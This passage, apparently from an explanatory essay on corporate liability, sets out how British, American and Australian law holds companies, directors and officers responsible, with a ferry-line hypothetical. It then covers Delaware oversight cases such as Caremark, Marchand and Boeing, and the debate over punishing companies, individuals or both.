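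Penalties under the regime have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a colleague. Staley had done this himself, so regulators hardly needed the regime's map of responsibilities. The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB, was a better test of the map. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them fined Abarca £81,620. He had not caused the fault or known of it, but he was responsible for making sure that the supplier running the new system was ready, and he had not done so.

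Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension fund trustees since March 2025. Its "accountable persons" must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of the main financial laws. Regulators can disqualify those who don't. Firms must hold back part of every accountable person's bonus for at least four years, and reduce it if that person fails in their duties. Parliament did not adopt an earlier proposal to fine individuals for breaching these duties. Regulators did little to enforce the previous version of the regime, which applied only to banks. After Westpac's major failures to comply with anti-money-laundering laws, the banking regulator investigated whether the bank or its executives had broken the accountability rules, but closed the case in 2021 without taking action.

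In July 2025 the British government set out to halve the regime's administrative burden. The Treasury proposed requiring advance approval for fewer appointments and taking the rules on certifying less senior staff out of statute, so that regulators could write simpler ones. The regulators proposed giving firms more time to replace a senior manager who leaves suddenly. These changes concern paperwork more than the duty to take reasonable steps. But fewer approvals would weaken the regime if they meant that fewer people were named as responsible, because naming them is the main thing it adds to the ordinary law.

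### One warehouse and three people

Suppose the ferry line keeps food for its ships in several warehouses and sells the surplus to hotels. Omar manages one of the warehouses. In March he finds rat droppings in the flour but keeps sending it out, and he signs a statement telling a hotel that the warehouse is clean. Priya, the chief operating officer, is in charge of all the warehouses. In January an inspector wrote to her about rats at another one, and she left the problem to her staff without asking about the other warehouses. Grace, an outside director, attends six board meetings a year and has heard nothing about rats. Hotel guests fall ill.

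In this example, British and American law both apply. In the last two rows, the ferry line is instead a bank, and the same three people have behaved in the same way over a failure in its banking business.

| Rule | Omar, site manager | Priya, chief operating officer | Grace, outside director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fraud on the hotel | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Accessory to the company's civil wrong | Liable | Not liable, as she did not know the essential facts | Not liable |
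| Consent or connivance | Probably too junior to be an officer | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Neglect | Probably too junior, but may have broken his own duty as an employee | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Responsible corporate officer | Guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Not a senior manager, though basic conduct rules apply to him | Probably in breach | Not a senior manager unless she chairs the board or a key committee |
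| Australian regime | Not an accountable person | Probably in breach | An accountable person, but probably not in breach |

Most of the outcomes for Priya depend on the January letter. Like the Philadelphia letter to Park, it gave her a reason to check the other warehouses. Without it she might escape a charge of neglect, though an American prosecutor could still argue that she should have had a system that found rats. Grace is unlikely to be personally liable for the state of the warehouse, because a single director cannot order anyone to clean it. Whether she has failed in her duty to the ferry line is a separate question.

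Suppose Omar had emailed photographs of the droppings to both women. If Priya told him to carry on, she would have consented to the offence. If Grace read the email and kept quiet, she might be found to have connived in it, even though she had no power to give orders. If instead Priya had asked to close the warehouse and the chief executive had refused, she would have a good answer to a charge of neglect, and could argue under *Park* that she was powerless. An American jury might still ask whether she could have stopped the deliveries while she argued with the chief executive.

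## What must directors and officers do to oversee risk?

Hotel guests and prosecutors are unlikely to succeed against Grace, the outside director who had heard nothing about the rats, but the ferry line itself might. A director owes duties to her company, and if she breaches them, the company can sue her for the resulting losses.

### Care, loyalty and who can sue

In Delaware, the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act honestly and put the company's interests before their own. Carla, who voted for a new ferry route because the port authority had bribed her, broke the duty of loyalty. A director who voted for the same route without reading the forecast may have broken the duty of care.

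Directors don't owe these duties to customers, so the guests who fell ill cannot sue for breach of them. Normally the board decides whether the company should sue, and directors seldom want to sue one another. Delaware therefore allows a shareholder to sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and the company keeps the money. If the ferry line lost $10 million over the rats and a shareholder with 1% of the shares won all of it back, her shares would be worth about $100,000 more, but she would receive no cash. In practice lawyers drive these suits, because the court awards their fees from what the company recovers.

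The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially. She usually argues that these directors would probably be liable themselves. She has to give specific facts about each director before any witness has testified. If she gets past this stage, the board can still appoint a committee of uninvolved directors to take over the claim and ask the court to end it. In January 2026 the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of these cases, refused such a request from a committee at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Special Litigation Committee's Motion To Terminate* (2026) explains that the judge doubted the independence of one of the committee's two members.

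### The business judgment rule

When directors make a business decision, Delaware judges presume that they acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interests. Unless a shareholder who sues rebuts that presumption, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise, because judges are not experts in running companies and a risk that failed looks worse in hindsight. Shareholders can also spread their money over many companies, so they may want each board to take risks that directors afraid of liability would avoid.

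The best-known case in which the rule failed to protect a board is *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railway wagon leasing company Trans Union, agreed to sell it to the financier Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, 48% above the last market price. Van Gorkom described the deal to his board for about twenty minutes, and the directors approved it within two hours. They had not read the contract, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that they had been grossly negligent. The directors had no way of knowing whether the price was good, though it may well have been. The suit settled for $23.5 million. Insurance covered about $10 million, and Pritzker paid most of the rest.

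Directors were alarmed and insurers raised their prices. In 1986 the Delaware legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its company law, which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. Most large Delaware companies have adopted such a waiver. The waiver cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. Since 2022 a charter can also protect senior officers, but not against suits brought on the company's behalf.

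After 1986, then, a shareholder who wanted damages from directors usually had to show something worse than carelessness.

### When the board decides nothing

Unlike the Trans Union directors, who made a decision too quickly, directors in oversight cases made no decision, because nobody told them about a problem or because they ignored it. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of the equipment maker Allis-Chalmers, whose staff had fixed prices, could trust their employees until something made them suspicious. Under that rule, Grace's ignorance would be a complete defense.

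Chancellor William Allen took a stricter view in *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. He thought the Caremark directors had probably done so, and approved a settlement that gave the company no money. He also wrote that this kind of claim was possibly the hardest to win in company law.

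The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v Ritter* (2006), after the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. The court dismissed the suit but defined two ways of breaching the duty:

- *Having no system*: the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- *Ignoring the system*: they set one up but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations".

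In both cases the directors must have known they were not doing their job. The court treated this as a breach of loyalty, because a director who knowingly neglects the company is not acting in good faith. A charter cannot waive liability for such a breach.

Allen defended the demanding standard by arguing that capable people would otherwise refuse to serve on boards, which would hurt shareholders. The drawback is that directors can do their job badly for years without being liable, as long as they were trying. Delaware judges also assess each director's state of mind separately, so they cannot combine what six directors half knew to find that one of them acted in bad faith. A jury, by contrast, could combine what the Bank of New England's tellers knew to determine what the bank knew.

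After the ignition switch recall, General Motors shareholders sued the company's directors, who according to press reports had rarely discussed vehicle safety. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock applied this standard and dismissed the suit in 2015. He reasoned that GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, and that poor oversight of a badly run company does not amount to bad faith.

### Ice cream and aeroplanes

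In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit of this kind go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries of Texas had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria, which killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must report on it. The company argued that it had safety manuals and passed inspections. Chief Justice Leo Strine replied that these showed what managers had done, not that the directors had tried to supervise them. He wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019) describes the judgment as a reminder that food safety controls must reach the highest levels of a company.

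*Marchand* clarifies what Grace must do. The ferry line's board needs a regular way of hearing about the safety of its ships, because its business depends on it. Rats in a warehouse are less central to that business, so a court would probably be more forgiving if the board had no system for hearing about them. *Marchand* also makes the GM ruling look generous, since vehicle safety is as central to a car maker as food safety is to Blue Bell.

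In February 2026, the Blue Bell case became the first oversight claim to go to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) describes its unusual route there. A board committee investigated, decided the company should pursue the claims itself, and in 2024 handed them back to the estate of the shareholder who had started the suit. The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, had meanwhile pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine.

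At the trial, a Blue Bell vice president testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale (Kay, 2026, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*). The directors can say that he kept this from them, but the shareholder's complaint is that Blue Bell had no reporting system, which is most useful when the chief executive would rather the board didn't know. The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about the company's reporting had "raised the court's eyebrows". No ruling has been reported yet.

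Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the shareholders' suit proceed. According to the D&O Diary's *Del Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to set up a safety committee of independent directors and to appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise.

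Zurn had dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. It became clear that officers have an oversight duty only in January 2023, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled in a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's. He held that the duty is usually limited to an officer's own area of the business. A head of personnel must watch for harassment and report it upwards. He needn't audit the accounts, but he should report an obvious fraud if he comes across one. An officer, like a director, breaches the duty only by acting in bad faith. Laster later dismissed the whole case because the McDonald's board had responded to the problem.

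Under this rule Priya, the ferry line's chief operating officer, is much more exposed to liability than Grace. Priya is responsible for the warehouses, and an inspector had written to her about rats. She left the matter to her staff, which was careless, but a shareholder would still have to show that she knew she was neglecting her duty.

### Boeing and the missing bolts

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 as it climbed past 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair rivets, then closed the panel without replacing the bolts, inspecting the work or recording that they had opened it. Nobody died, but regulators limited Boeing's production, and shareholders sued its directors and officers again.

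By then the board could show extensive oversight. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, noted that the directors had discussed safety at every meeting, and that the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders used this record against the directors. Their complaint devoted 95 pages to the board's own reports of inexperienced workers, defective parts, debris left in aircraft and false or missing records, and called nearly all of it a red flag, a warning that directors must not ignore.

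Zurn dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. She quoted the defendants' remark that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and gave several reasons for finding no bad faith:

- Many reports concerned ordinary business risks, such as a shortage of skilled staff. Directors have wide freedom to decide how to handle those, but none to let the company break the law.
- Some concerned problems that played no part in the accident, such as debris and badly tracked tools.
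- Where staff had wrongly certified work as finished, managers had told the board what they were doing about it, though in 2023 they admitted that they had seen no "meaningful improvement".
- The directors knew that the aviation regulator had opened investigations, but the shareholders had not shown that they knew these were about missing records of removed parts.

The last reason is the most troubling because a missing record of that kind played a part in the accident. A director who reads that the regulator has sent "Letters of Investigation" could ask what they are about. The answer may oblige her to act, whereas failing to ask is merely careless. An English court applying the neglect test in safety law would consider whether the letters should have put her on enquiry. In Delaware she is liable only if she deliberately avoided the question, which is very hard to prove.

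The shareholders also argued that the board had knowingly set production targets that Boeing could not meet lawfully. Zurn contrasted their claim with the suit over Massey Energy, a coal company that shareholders accused of flouting mine safety law for profit. Directors who knowingly have their company break the law are disloyal even if the company gains. But Boeing had repeatedly delayed its targets when problems arose, which was evidence against the shareholders' claim.

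Law firms have read the decision as good news for boards. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), judges refused to dismiss several oversight suits in the two years after *Marchand*, but since 2023 they have dismissed claims against the directors of several companies and let other claims proceed.

The recent suits that survived dismissal involved boards that could show little oversight. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let most of a suit go ahead against former directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent, who had allegedly failed to set up systems for complying with drug safety rules (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). In January 2026 it did the same in a suit over the property brokerage eXp, whose directors and senior officers had allegedly failed to respond in good faith to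 clear signs of sexual misconduct, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). A suit against the investment firm B. Riley failed because the alleged misconduct was that of outsiders in whom it had invested. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports that directors must oversee their own company, not the outsiders it invests in, even when it has a lot of money at stake.

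### What shareholders can see

Before they sue, shareholders need to know what the directors knew. Section 220 of Delaware's company law lets them inspect a company's books for a proper purpose. In 2025 Zurn ruled that Boeing's shareholders could draft their complaint only from records they had obtained under that section (Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025)). For the suit over the crashes, Boeing had handed over more than 630,000 pages this way.

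In March 2025 the Delaware legislature narrowed section 220. A shareholder can now normally get only a fixed list of formal documents, mainly the charter and bylaws, the minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received for those meetings, and the last three years' annual accounts. To see emails or text messages, she must show a compelling need and give strong evidence that they are essential. If the company never kept minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. Bloomberg Law describes the change as a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims and to the departure of some well-known companies from Delaware.

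The new limits probably matter little to a shareholder who claims that the board had no system. The evidence against Blue Bell's directors was that their minutes did not mention food safety, and a shareholder could still obtain those minutes. A claim that directors ignored a warning will be harder to support, because the most damaging evidence may be a private email to the chairman. The change also benefits boards that hold more of their real discussion by email, although the Boeing directors benefited from having an extensive written record.

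Companies can also leave Delaware for states with more permissive laws on directors' liability, such as Nevada. The Delaware Supreme Court has made this easier by holding that directors who moved a company to Nevada did not gain a material personal benefit from the move that would require closer review (Morris James, 2026). Texas has written into statute the presumption that directors act in good faith.

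### Australia: a regulator that sues directors

In Australia, section 180 of the Corporations Act requires directors to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. The companies regulator, ASIC, can sue directors who fall short, and it does not have to prove bad faith or ask the board's permission. A court can fine those directors or ban them from managing companies.

*ASIC v Healey* (2011) concerned the directors of Centro, a shopping centre owner, who had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The company's staff and outside accountants had missed the error. Justice John Middleton held that the directors should have caught it, because they knew about the debts and anyone who read the accounts carefully would have seen the mistake. He thought directors can delegate a great deal but not the reading and understanding of the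 accounts. He imposed light penalties, fining the chief executive A$30,000, banning the finance chief for two years, and giving the outside directors no fine or ban.

ASIC later tested how much further these duties go by suing eleven directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment. Star did billions of dollars of business with Suncity, which brought wealthy gamblers from Asia and had reported links to crime. It also let customers gamble with Chinese bank cards, which the card company prohibited, and misled its own bank about this. Customers obtained more than A$900 million that way between 2013 and 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Two executives admitted breaches before the trial, and in March 2026 Justice Michael Lee found that two more had breached their duties. He cleared all seven outside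 directors, and ASIC did not appeal. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) gives the penalties.

| Defendant | Penalty | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mathias Bekier, chief executive | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin, chief legal and risk officer | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | A$180,000 | 18 months |
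| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | A$60,000 | 9 months |
| Seven outside directors | None | None |

Bekier and Martin filed appeals in July 2026. Lee faulted them largely for not telling the board what they knew, which also helps to explain why the directors escaped liability. According to *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026), ASIC could not show that a reasonable outside director who knew what these directors knew would have taken the steps ASIC said they should have taken. Directors may rely on managers unless they know, or with ordinary care would know, of a reason not to. Lee still rejected the argument that nobody could be expected to read such thick board papers, and observed that the evidence did not show a board pressing its managers with hard questions.

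The outside directors of Star and of Boeing both won, under very different rules. In Australia, ASIC did not have to prove that Star's directors knew they were neglecting their duty, but it did have to say exactly what they should have done. The easier standard made a difference to the executives. Among other breaches, Lee found that Bekier had failed to deal properly with an auditor's critical report, which would not be enough in Delaware without bad faith.

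### Shell's climate plan

British directors must also use reasonable care, and they must act in the way they believe in good faith will most benefit the company. A shareholder needs a judge's permission to go on with a claim on the company's behalf. In February 2023 the environmental law charity ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in Shell, asked for permission to pursue a claim against its eleven directors. It argued that Shell's plan for cutting emissions left the company exposed to the financial risks of climate change, and that the directors were not complying with a Dutch court's order to cut emissions faster. (A Dutch appeal court has since removed the order's target.)

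Mr Justice Trower refused ClientEarth permission to continue its claim, first on the papers in May 2023 and again after a hearing in July. He held that directors have to balance climate risk against many other things, and that ClientEarth had to show that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's plan. He also inferred from ClientEarth's tiny shareholding that it was suing mainly to advance its own climate policy. The Court of Appeal declined to hear an appeal.

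English law has no formal business judgment rule, but Trower's reasoning gives directors much the same freedom as one would. ClientEarth's claim was difficult because Shell's board had considered climate change and reached a view about it. A shareholder would have a better claim against a board that had never discussed the subject.

### Who pays?

In Delaware, waivers remove most claims for carelessness. British and Australian law does not allow such waivers of directors' liability to the company. Directors everywhere also rely on indemnities and insurance. An indemnity is the company's promise to cover what a director has to pay. Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company usually buys, covers much of what an indemnity cannot. For example, a Delaware company may not indemnify its directors for damages they owe to the company itself, since it would be paying itself with its own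 money, but its insurer may pay those damages.

Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only after a court has established it in a final ruling, so directors accused of bad faith have a strong reason to settle. The table shows roughly how the protections work when someone sues on a Delaware company's behalf.

| | Careless decision | Alleged bad faith, settled | Bad faith proved at trial |
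|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver in the charter | No damages due | No protection | No protection |
| Indemnity | Legal costs | Legal costs, if the director acted in good faith | Normally nothing |
| Insurance | Legal costs | Usually the settlement and costs | Possibly nothing |

In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner looked for cases since 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything themselves in suits under company or securities law. They found 13 in 25 years, though their search may have missed some confidential payments. The largest payments followed the accounting frauds at Enron, whose outside directors paid $13 million, and WorldCom, whose directors paid almost $25 million. In a typical case, the company was insolvent, its insurance was too small and the evidence against the directors was damaging. They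 concluded that outside directors mostly risk their time and reputation, not their savings.

Klausner and Jason Hegland later studied settlements of securities class actions and again found that insurers usually paid and individuals seldom did. The sums in oversight suits have grown since then. Bloomberg Law reports settlements of $190 million at Meta, over its handling of users' data, and $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora, over suspicious opioid orders. These settlements are large enough to worry insurers, who can charge more or demand better controls, but we can learn little from them about what any director paid.

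Blue Bell is different because its leaders went to trial without insurance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). Any damages would go to Blue Bell, so the company could not indemnify the leaders either. If the judge finds that they acted in bad faith, they may have to pay the damages themselves.

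## Should the law punish the company, its people or both?

Blue Bell's former leaders are waiting to hear whether they must pay, while in the ignition switch case General Motors paid and prosecutors charged none of its staff. The philosophical question of whether companies really decide things may not settle which is the right target, though it might seem that the law should punish the company if they do and the people who make the decisions if they don't.

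### Fiction, real entity or web of contracts

Lawyers have long argued about what a company is. The fiction theory holds that only human beings are persons and that the law pretends a company is one for convenience. In the nineteenth century, the German jurist Otto von Gierke argued that an organised group is a real entity with a will of its own, and the historian F. W. Maitland brought this theory to English readers. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a firm as a web of contracts among shareholders, lenders, managers, workers and suppliers. They thought it seriously misleading to ask what the firm itself wants or owes to society.

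Convicting a company looks natural on the real entity theory, but on the fiction theory it looks like punishing a character in a story. On the contract theory, a fine is a cost that somebody ends up paying through the contracts.

The American philosopher John Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, argued that courts need not settle what a company is by nature, because calling it a legal person means only that it has certain rights and duties. Similarly, a wine can be called "dry" without having the properties of dry solids. He accepted that it would be silly to give legal duties to a tree, but his reason was that the tree would behave the same way with or without them, whereas people and companies act differently when the law gives them duties.

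Dewey's evidence was that people had used each theory for opposite ends. He traced the fiction theory to Pope Innocent IV, whose ban on excommunicating colleges and towns meant, on Dewey's reading, that the penalty should fall on every member instead. American companies later used the same theory to escape obligations. Opponents of trade unions called the unions real persons so that courts could make them pay damages, while supporters of the unions said the same to defend them against outside control. People have also used the contract theory, which came after Dewey, for opposite ends. Some economists use it to argue that there is no company to punish, and others use it to argue that fining companies works, because a company can write contracts that pass the pressure on to its managers.

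Dewey's test justifies fining a company if the fine changes what companies do. His argument leaves open whether a company can *deserve* a fine. Therefore, only punishment meant to condemn companies for deciding badly depends on the assumption that companies make decisions.

### The case for abolition

John Coffee (2022), an American law professor who has written about corporate punishment for more than forty years, writes that a criminal law scholar has no better way to look innovative than to attack corporate criminal liability. He cites Albert Alschuler, who compared such liability to the ancient practices of deodand, the punishment of animals and objects that had caused harm, and frankpledge, the punishment of a whole group when one of its members escaped arrest.

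Strudler wants prosecutors to stop charging companies. He argues that the guilty agents at Volkswagen were some of its managers and engineers, and that blaming the company as well dilutes and degrades our practices of blame and punishment. The legal philosopher John Hasnas reaches the same conclusion without asking whether companies are agents. In a 2012 article, he argues that the only practical use of calling companies morally responsible is to license punishing them. Because that punishment would fall on shareholders who did nothing wrong, he thinks we should not call companies morally responsible.

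Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, calls this the overspill problem. He argues that a fine lowers the value of the shares and makes lenders' claims riskier. If the fine is large enough to threaten the company, managers lay off staff who gained nothing from the crime. A company with weak competitors can also raise its prices, so that the customers the law was meant to protect pay the fine.

Shareholders are the least sympathetic of these victims, since the crime may have raised their dividends. But those who collected the dividends may have sold their shares before the company was fined. Civil damages also cause overspill. Coffee imagines crisp makers who fix prices and overcharge by three cents a bag, or $100 million in total. American law trebles the damages to $300 million, most of which goes to grocery chains. Some of the makers close plants, and the people who ate the crisps get nothing.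 So anyone who opposes criminal fines only because they harm innocent people should worry about civil damages too. Hasnas can answer that damages are at least meant to repair a loss, while punishment is supposed to fall on the guilty.

In "Corporate Crime" (1996), Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes make an economic case for leaving companies to the civil courts. They argue that a company should pay for the harm it causes, adjusted for the chance that it escapes detection, and that civil damages can achieve this. If prosecutors seek a fine on top of the damages, the regulator's penalty and the lost reputation, the total becomes too large, and the company will spend more on monitoring its staff than the harm justifies.

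This assumes that civil courts adjust damages correctly. Damages should be tripled if the law catches one offender in three, and left unadjusted only if it catches everyone. Criminal investigators can also search offices and tap telephones, which makes detection more likely. But large penalties can frighten innocent companies into settling. Coffee describes the makers of cardboard boxes accused in 1978 of fixing prices. Most of them settled private suits, for an estimated $310 million in all, while two of the largest pleaded not guilty to the criminal charge and were acquitted.

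### The deterrence trap

Coffee's best-known argument concerns whether any fine on the company can be large enough. Suppose a crime brings a company a gain *g*, the chance that the law catches and convicts it is *p*, and the fine is *F*. On the standard economic account, the crime doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *g*, which means that *F* > *g* / *p*.

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Take a crime that gains $10 million and a company worth $60 million.

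| Chance of being caught | Fine needed | Can the company pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Over $20 million | Yes |
| 1 in 4 | Over $40 million | Yes |
| 1 in 6 | Over $60 million | No |
| 1 in 10 | Over $100 million | No |

If the chance of being fined is one in ten, even a fine that takes everything the company has costs it only $6 million on average, which is less than the crime brings in. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. Setting a higher fine makes no difference, because a company that can't pay $100 million can't pay $500 million either.

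How often the trap arises depends on how often companies are caught, which nobody knows. Coffee thinks most corporate crimes are easy to hide, because people who overpay or breathe in a poison may never find out. In a 2021 post on Oxford Law Blogs, he estimated that the chance of detection for many white-collar crimes is probably under 25%. In 1981 he doubted that more than a few companies, if any, could pay $100 million. That is out of date, since Volkswagen's criminal penalty was many times larger. The trap is now mainly a problem with smaller companies, or with crimes whose gains are enormous.

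Prison does not have this limit, since a poor manager fears it as much as a rich one. Coffee gives another reason for punishing individuals, which applies to companies of any size. Suppose a division manager thinks a crime has a 40% chance of getting the company convicted, but that he has a 50% chance of losing his job for missing a profit target if he doesn't commit it. The company would reject the crime, but he may well commit it, and a larger fine on the company would hardly affect him.

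If only the manager is punished, his successor faces the same pressure. In the companies Coffee describes, head office demands, say, 15% more profit and lets the division decide how to get it, and that target remains after the manager goes to prison. Coffee therefore wants prosecutors to pursue the company and its people together. This also takes fewer resources, because the same evidence can be used against both and each defendant has a reason to implicate the other.

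Judges are often reluctant to impose heavy fines because they can see who will pay. In the American price-fixing case over electrical equipment that came to court in 1961, the average company was fined $16,550. Coffee's remedy is the equity fine, which a company pays in new shares. Columbia Law School's *Suits in Cuffs* describes his current version, in which up to 20% of the company's stock goes to a government fund for victims. If the $60 million company has 8 million shares and issues 2 million more to the fund, the fund owns $12 million of the company and each old share falls from $7.50 to $6. The company loses no cash, so it has no need to lay anyone off, and managers who hold shares lose along with the other shareholders.

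The equity fine avoids most of the overspill, but innocent shareholders still pay. It also cannot exceed what the company is worth, so it can be larger than a cash fine only when the company has value that it cannot turn into cash.

### Why convict the company at all?

Pettit worries that if the law doesn't punish companies, people could organise themselves to profit from harms while none of them is fully to blame. But civil damages would take away some of those profits, so his argument for punishment needs a reason to think damages aren't enough.

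Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued in the 1960s that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. The law professor Dan Kahan later applied this to companies. If a company poisons a river and only has to pay for it, the law seems to let companies poison rivers at a price, whereas a conviction rejects that valuation. The company need not feel anything for this to work, because the audience is the public, the victims and other companies. Strudler would object that condemning something that did no wrong is a false statement, however many people hear it. That objection is fair if Volkswagen was never an agent, so anyone who values conviction for its message still has to ask whether companies are agents.

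A more practical reason is that only the company can provide some remedies. Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, argues that individuals can seldom pay adequate fines or compensation, and that they cannot change the company's policies from prison. He also thinks charging only the company makes sense for some offences, such as regulatory breaches that don't require intent, or serious harm done by low-level staff.

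Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, distrust arguments that start from the need to hold somebody responsible. They accuse Pettit, and the business ethicist Patricia Werhane before him, of concluding that companies are agents because they wanted companies to be responsible. They also cite the business scholar Ian Maitland's warning that confusion about what a company is gives insiders "an open invitation to abuses". In a settlement, for example, managers can admit that "the company" did wrong and pay with the shareholders' money. Werle, writing in the Yale Law Journal, describes a popular belief that American managers avoid prosecution this way.

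Caulfield and Laufer conclude that people on several sides have abused the idea that companies can be agents, but they don't conclude that the idea is false. Blaming a company need not excuse its members, so their warning is a stronger objection to prosecutors who stop once the company has paid than to the view that companies really are agents.

### Making the company find its own culprits

The Australian scholars Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite tried to design a procedure that would reach both. Their proposal, which they set out most fully in *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993), uses the company's knowledge of its own affairs. Take the winch that jammed on the ferry line's lifeboat. In outline, the procedure would run like this:

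1. The prosecution proves that the ferry line's operations caused the deaths in a way the law forbids. It does not yet have to prove a guilty mind.
2. The court orders the ferry line to investigate, to report who was responsible at every level, and to say how it will discipline them, compensate the families and prevent a repetition.
3. The court examines the report and checks that the company does what it promised.
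4. If the ferry line complies, it can avoid the heavier penalties. If it stalls or blames a convenient clerk, the court punishes it for that, and for repeated defiance could in the end close it down.

In the last step, the company is at fault for how it reacted, so the court does not need to add up what different employees knew in January. Judging the reaction also weakens the deterrence trap. The original offence may have had a one in ten chance of being discovered, but a judge who has ordered a report will almost certainly notice if it never arrives, so a fine the company can afford is enough to make it comply.

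Managers who run the investigation may blame their subordinates. A congresswoman made a similar complaint about GM's inquiry. Staff would also face private discipline without the protections of a criminal trial. Judicial supervision is meant to address both problems, but the judge must be able to tell from a report whether anyone more senior was also responsible.

Braithwaite (2022) still builds on Fisse's principle that all who are responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it. He argues that maximising corporate punishment does not lead to justice, and wants governments to fund detection, warnings and efforts to persuade companies to repair harm, as well as more prosecutions.

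### How often individuals are charged

According to The New Rambler's *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?*, the United States keeps no official register of corporate offenders, so Brandon Garrett built one. His 2015 article covers 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors deferred or dropped a case against a company on conditions. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in connection with 104 of these agreements, or 34%.

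| What happened to the people charged | Number |
|---|---|
| Charged | 414 |
| Pleaded guilty | 266 |
| Convicted at trial | 42 |
| Charges dismissed before trial | 52 |
| Acquitted | 11 |
| Sent to jail or prison | 128 |

In all, 128 people were jailed across 306 corporate settlements. The average sentence was 18 months counting those who received probation, and 40 months among those jailed. Most defendants were middle managers of some kind, but 26 were chief executives and 28 were chief financial officers. Prosecutors lost about 15% of the cases, which Garrett says is far more than usual in federal white-collar work.

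The losses suggest that prosecutors aren't simply ignoring easy cases. If they were, we would expect them to win nearly all the cases they did bring. Garrett thinks that intent is hard to prove inside a complex organisation, and that prosecutors haven't made individuals a priority in most fields, though they have in price-fixing. He worries about the people they do charge, because the company supplies much of the evidence and its senior managers control the negotiations.

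Prosecutors had more success after hundreds of American savings banks failed in the 1980s, when they charged more than 1,100 managers and executives and won 839 convictions (Woll, 2021). In getAbstract's interview *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, Coffee blames the contrast with the 2008 financial crisis mainly on federal prosecutors having fewer resources than huge financial institutions. He adds that decisions were spread so widely that it is hard to name one person who made them.

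Garrett also notes that agreements letting a defendant avoid conviction by reforming are common for companies, but that federal prosecutors offer them to only a tiny fraction of individuals. Garrett (2020) quotes Judge Emmet Sullivan's comment that "people are no less prone to rehabilitation than corporations."

### Do penalties deter?

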